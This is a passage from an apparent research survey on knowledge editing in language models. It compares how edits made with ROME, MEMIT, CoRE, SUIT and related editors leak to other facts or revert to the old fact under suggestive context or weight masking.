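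Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix, then copied single vectors from the prefixed run into the unprefixed one to find where the old answer comes back. Copying a vector from an earlier layer at the last subject token made the new answer less probable. Copying one from a later layer at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

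They also translated these vectors into vocabulary words. The prefix weakened the new answer at the subject, but the old answer still ranked below it there. The old answer arrives later, through attention. When they switched off the attention heads that promoted the old answer in Llama-3 after ROME edits, its average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while that of the new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. These heads therefore cause only part of the reversion.

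The update rule may explain the weakening. ROME averages the key over random prefixes that rarely relate to the old answer, so a prefix about Bill Gates may move the key further than the edit allows for.

The source of the old answer is less certain. All three prefixes name or describe that answer, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving a stored fact.

### Contexts that only hint at the old answer

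In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested subtler contexts. Their benchmark, CHED, covers 21,782 CounterFact edits. For each edit, they collected entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and kept the rare, closely related ones. GPT-4o mini then wrote a short sentence using each one. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Other sentences name the subject or one of the answers directly.

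An edit passes only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and omit the old one. The table shows the pass rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after 1,000 edits. CoRE is the researchers' own editor.

| Text before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
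| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Related to the new answer | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

A sentence that is merely related to the old answer lowers MEMIT's pass rate by 18 points, so copying from the prompt cannot explain all reversion. When the sentence came in a user's message, MEMIT passed 73.9% of the time after related sentences and 87.4% after random ones, so the drop is not just an effect of adding text. The strict scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a model that answers "soccer" and then mentions basketball also fails.

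The unedited model's results suggest that ordinary facts are vulnerable too. A sentence naming the new answer raises the share of outputs that contain that answer and omit the true one from 1.3% to 40.1%. A sentence naming the old answer lowers MEMIT's score by 44.5 points. The two changes are not equivalent, because an edited model fails even if it names both answers. Still, part of an edit's apparent fragility may be the normal effect of mentioning a name.

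CoRE changes MEMIT's search for the value in two ways. It replaces MEMIT's neutral prefixes, which begin with words such as "The" or "Because", with combinations of the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty for differences between the model's internal vectors under different prefixes:

L_prefix = (λ / LD) · Σ_l Σ_{i<j} ‖ hᵢˡ − hⱼˡ ‖²

Here hᵢˡ is the vector in layer l with the i-th prefix, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, and λ is the penalty weight. When sentences naming the old answer came before the prompt, the new prefixes alone raised the pass rate from 46.4% to 49.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 55.4%.

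Park and colleagues also checked which word in the context received the most attention. After CoRE edits, that word was less often related to the old answer and more often related to the new one.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues brought back old facts without changing the prompt. They trained a binary mask K, which sets some weights of the edited matrix Ŵ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and the model then uses Ŵ ⊙ K (the two multiplied entry by entry). All edits made with the same editor share one mask, so the mask cannot learn to undo each edit separately. The training loss favours the old object over the edit target, penalises masks that remove more than 10% of the weights, and keeps predictions close to the unedited model's.

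The ROME mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits. The MEMIT mask was trained on one batch of 1,000 edits and covered only the last edited layer. The table shows how the masks performed, in percent, on edits not used in training.

| Editor and model | Weights removed | Old fact preferred | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
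| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without a mask, the edited models preferred the old fact in at most 7.2% of cases. A mask could pass the main test just by making the edit target less likely, so the last column shows how often the model's original top prediction also came back. It did in most cases. The ROME mask also worked on ten relations absent from its training data, reversing 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2.

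Zeroing the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most reversed more than 90% of edits, with no training. However, this method requires the original weights and removes far more weights than the trained mask does. On GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights the mask removes are among those that ROME changed a lot. The mask therefore seems to rely on something that different edits have in common besides the size of their changes.

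Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. They think the edit writes an amplified signal at the subject, which later attention layers read so strongly that the old fact no longer reaches the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block contributed 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it had to the old answer's score before the edit. Attention in later layers also contributed much more. The mask removed most of both increases and left the later MLP blocks almost unchanged.

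The old fact plausibly survives the edit, since these editors change only one or a few of the model's matrices. The evidence for an overpowering signal is weaker in Llama-3.2, where the target's average probability after ROME edits was only about 0.02%.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need the shared mechanism. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and they did not test a random mask of the same size for comparison. Because they trained this mask to cancel ROME's changes, it would probably interfere with new ROME edits even if another mechanism could produce the same answer.

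### Whether edits need excess attention

SADR restrains the excess attention that edits attract, yet edit success stays near 99.8% on GPT-J and Llama-3. This suggests that edits don't need the excess attention to work.

SADR's selective rule may explain part of the conflict, because it still lets an edit draw more attention than before, up to a limit. But when Wang and colleagues penalised every head instead, edit success was only slightly lower, so the selective rule cannot be the main reason the edits survive.

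A difference in what the two groups measured probably explains more. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers contribute to the answer, which depends on what the heads find at the subject as well as how strongly they attend to it. SADR limits only the strength of attention. If the vector at "Microsoft" favours "Steve Jobs" strongly enough, a head can contribute his name to the answer while attending no more than usual. The mask weakens that vector directly. The masking experiments therefore support the claim that edits depend on an amplified signal at the subject, but not the stronger claim that heads must attend to the subject more than before.

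Edit success is also a coarse measure, and SADR does make the edit target less probable on paraphrases. Excess attention may often strengthen an edit that would have succeeded anyway. That extra strength could help the edit resist a misleading context, but SADR's scores for edit success and specificity don't measure that effect.

### A common cause or two faults

In one account, both failures occur because the edit attaches the new answer to the subject's tokens. "Steve Jobs" becomes linked to the word "Microsoft", while the model's knowledge of who founded the company stays in place. The new answer leaks because it appears whenever "Steve Jobs" does. When a context weakens the link, the edit reverts because the old knowledge is still there. The masking results and the weaker signal that Xie and colleagues found at the subject fit this account. So does Liu and colleagues' argument that editing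 creates shortcuts without changing what the model understands.

On the other account, the two failures have separate causes. Leakage comes from a new value that favours "Steve Jobs" under every relation, and reversion comes from a context that leads other attention heads to supply "Bill Gates". Both involve the subject and later attention, but so does most factual recall, so the overlap is weak evidence of a common cause. CHED gives this account some support, since a suggestive context also changes an unedited model's answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether the heads that bring back the old answer are the same ones that attend too strongly to the subject.

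A stronger edit should leak more and revert less, whichever account is right, so finding that leaky edits rarely revert would not rule out a common cause. A better test would make the edit depend more on the relation while holding constant the target's probability on the edit prompt.

The evidence so far fits a partly shared cause for leakage and reversion. An edit tied to the subject explains both why the edit leaks and why the old fact is still available. But reversion also needs something to favour the old answer, usually the context, and context can override unedited facts too.

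### The closest tests of both failures

Two studies measure both leakage and resistance to context for the same editors, though on different edits. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) introduces an editor that removes from the key the directions that many subjects share. It also limits the change in the value to two learned directions, mainly to make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely.

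On CHED, SUIT scored 93.7%, AlphaEdit 91.0% and MEMIT 74.5%. On the same-subject test in RippleEdits, with 100 single edits, SUIT scored 50.0%, AlphaEdit 59.7% and MEMIT 22.0%. MEMIT's result looks unreliable, because it also scored only 13% when the question used another name for the subject, compared with 79% on Llama-2-7B in the tests by Cao and colleagues. SUIT resisted context slightly better than AlphaEdit but also leaked more, as one would expect from a key tied more closely to the subject. With only 100 edits, however, the difference in leakage could be due to chance.

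Cao and colleagues used two tests with prompts that cast doubt on the edited fact. In the table, a high score on these tests means the edit held, and a high same-subject score means little leakage. SAKE is an earlier editor that adjusts the model's vectors in the final layer, and MEGA builds on it. All scores are percentages.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, doubt tests | GPT-2 XL, same-subject | Llama-2-7B, doubt tests | Llama-2-7B, same-subject |
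|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 / 7 | 27 | 3 / 41 | 53 |
| MEMIT | 25 / 3 | 38 | 12 / 54 | 41 |
| In-context editing | 6 / 1 | 39 | 0 / 5 | 86 |
| SAKE | 99 / 99 | 38 | 92 / 96 | 48 |
| MEGA | 100 / 100 | 32 | 100 / 97 | 33 |

An editing method can evidently fix leakage without fixing reversion, or the reverse. SAKE and MEGA almost always kept the new answer when the prompt cast doubt on it, but they protected the subject's other facts no better than MEMIT did on GPT-2 XL. In-context editing on Llama-2-7B leaked little but almost never kept the new answer when the prompt cast doubt on it.

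This suggests that leaking and reverting are separate faults, or at least that there is a trade-off between them, but the comparison is limited. The doubt tests used 120 CounterFact edits, while the same-subject tests used 120 from RippleEdits, where SAKE's edits succeeded less than half the time. SAKE and MEGA also change the model's vectors each time it reads a relevant prompt, so they may override a misleading context in a way that a single change to the weights cannot.

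Comparing ROME with MEMIT across papers doesn't settle the question either. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT reverted less often than ROME with all three of Xie and colleagues' prefixes. MEMIT leaked more than ROME on CounterFact_RS but less on EVOKE.

### What training for context does to leakage

CoRE allows a more direct test of whether edits that better resist context also leak more, because it changes only MEMIT's search. Its specificity score was almost the same as MEMIT's, at 34.8% versus 34.7% on Llama-3 and 25.6% versus 25.9% on Mistral-7B. But these scores come from same-relation questions, which SUIT's results show reveal little about the edited subject's other facts. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3, SUIT preserved 74.2% of same-relation answers and AlphaEdit only 31.0%, yet AlphaEdit did better on the same-subject test.

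CoRE could plausibly make same-subject leakage worse because it trains the value to produce the new answer in more contexts, none of which involves another relation. Similar training on paraphrases increased overfitting in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. CoRE's penalty might offset this by preventing the search from fitting each context too closely.

It is also unclear how LTI, SADR and Causal Path Alignment affect reversion, because their main tests do not include contexts that favour the old answer. LTI and SADR weaken the edit, and weaker edits may revert more easily, even if they depend less on the subject alone.

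Running CHED and a same-subject test on the same edits would answer both questions. The comparison would need to match the editors by the target's probability on the plain prompt and include unedited facts that the model predicts with equal confidence. If leaking and reverting have a common cause, edits that depend more on the relation should do less of both than ROME edits of the same strength. If the causes are separate, those edits should leak less but revert about as often.
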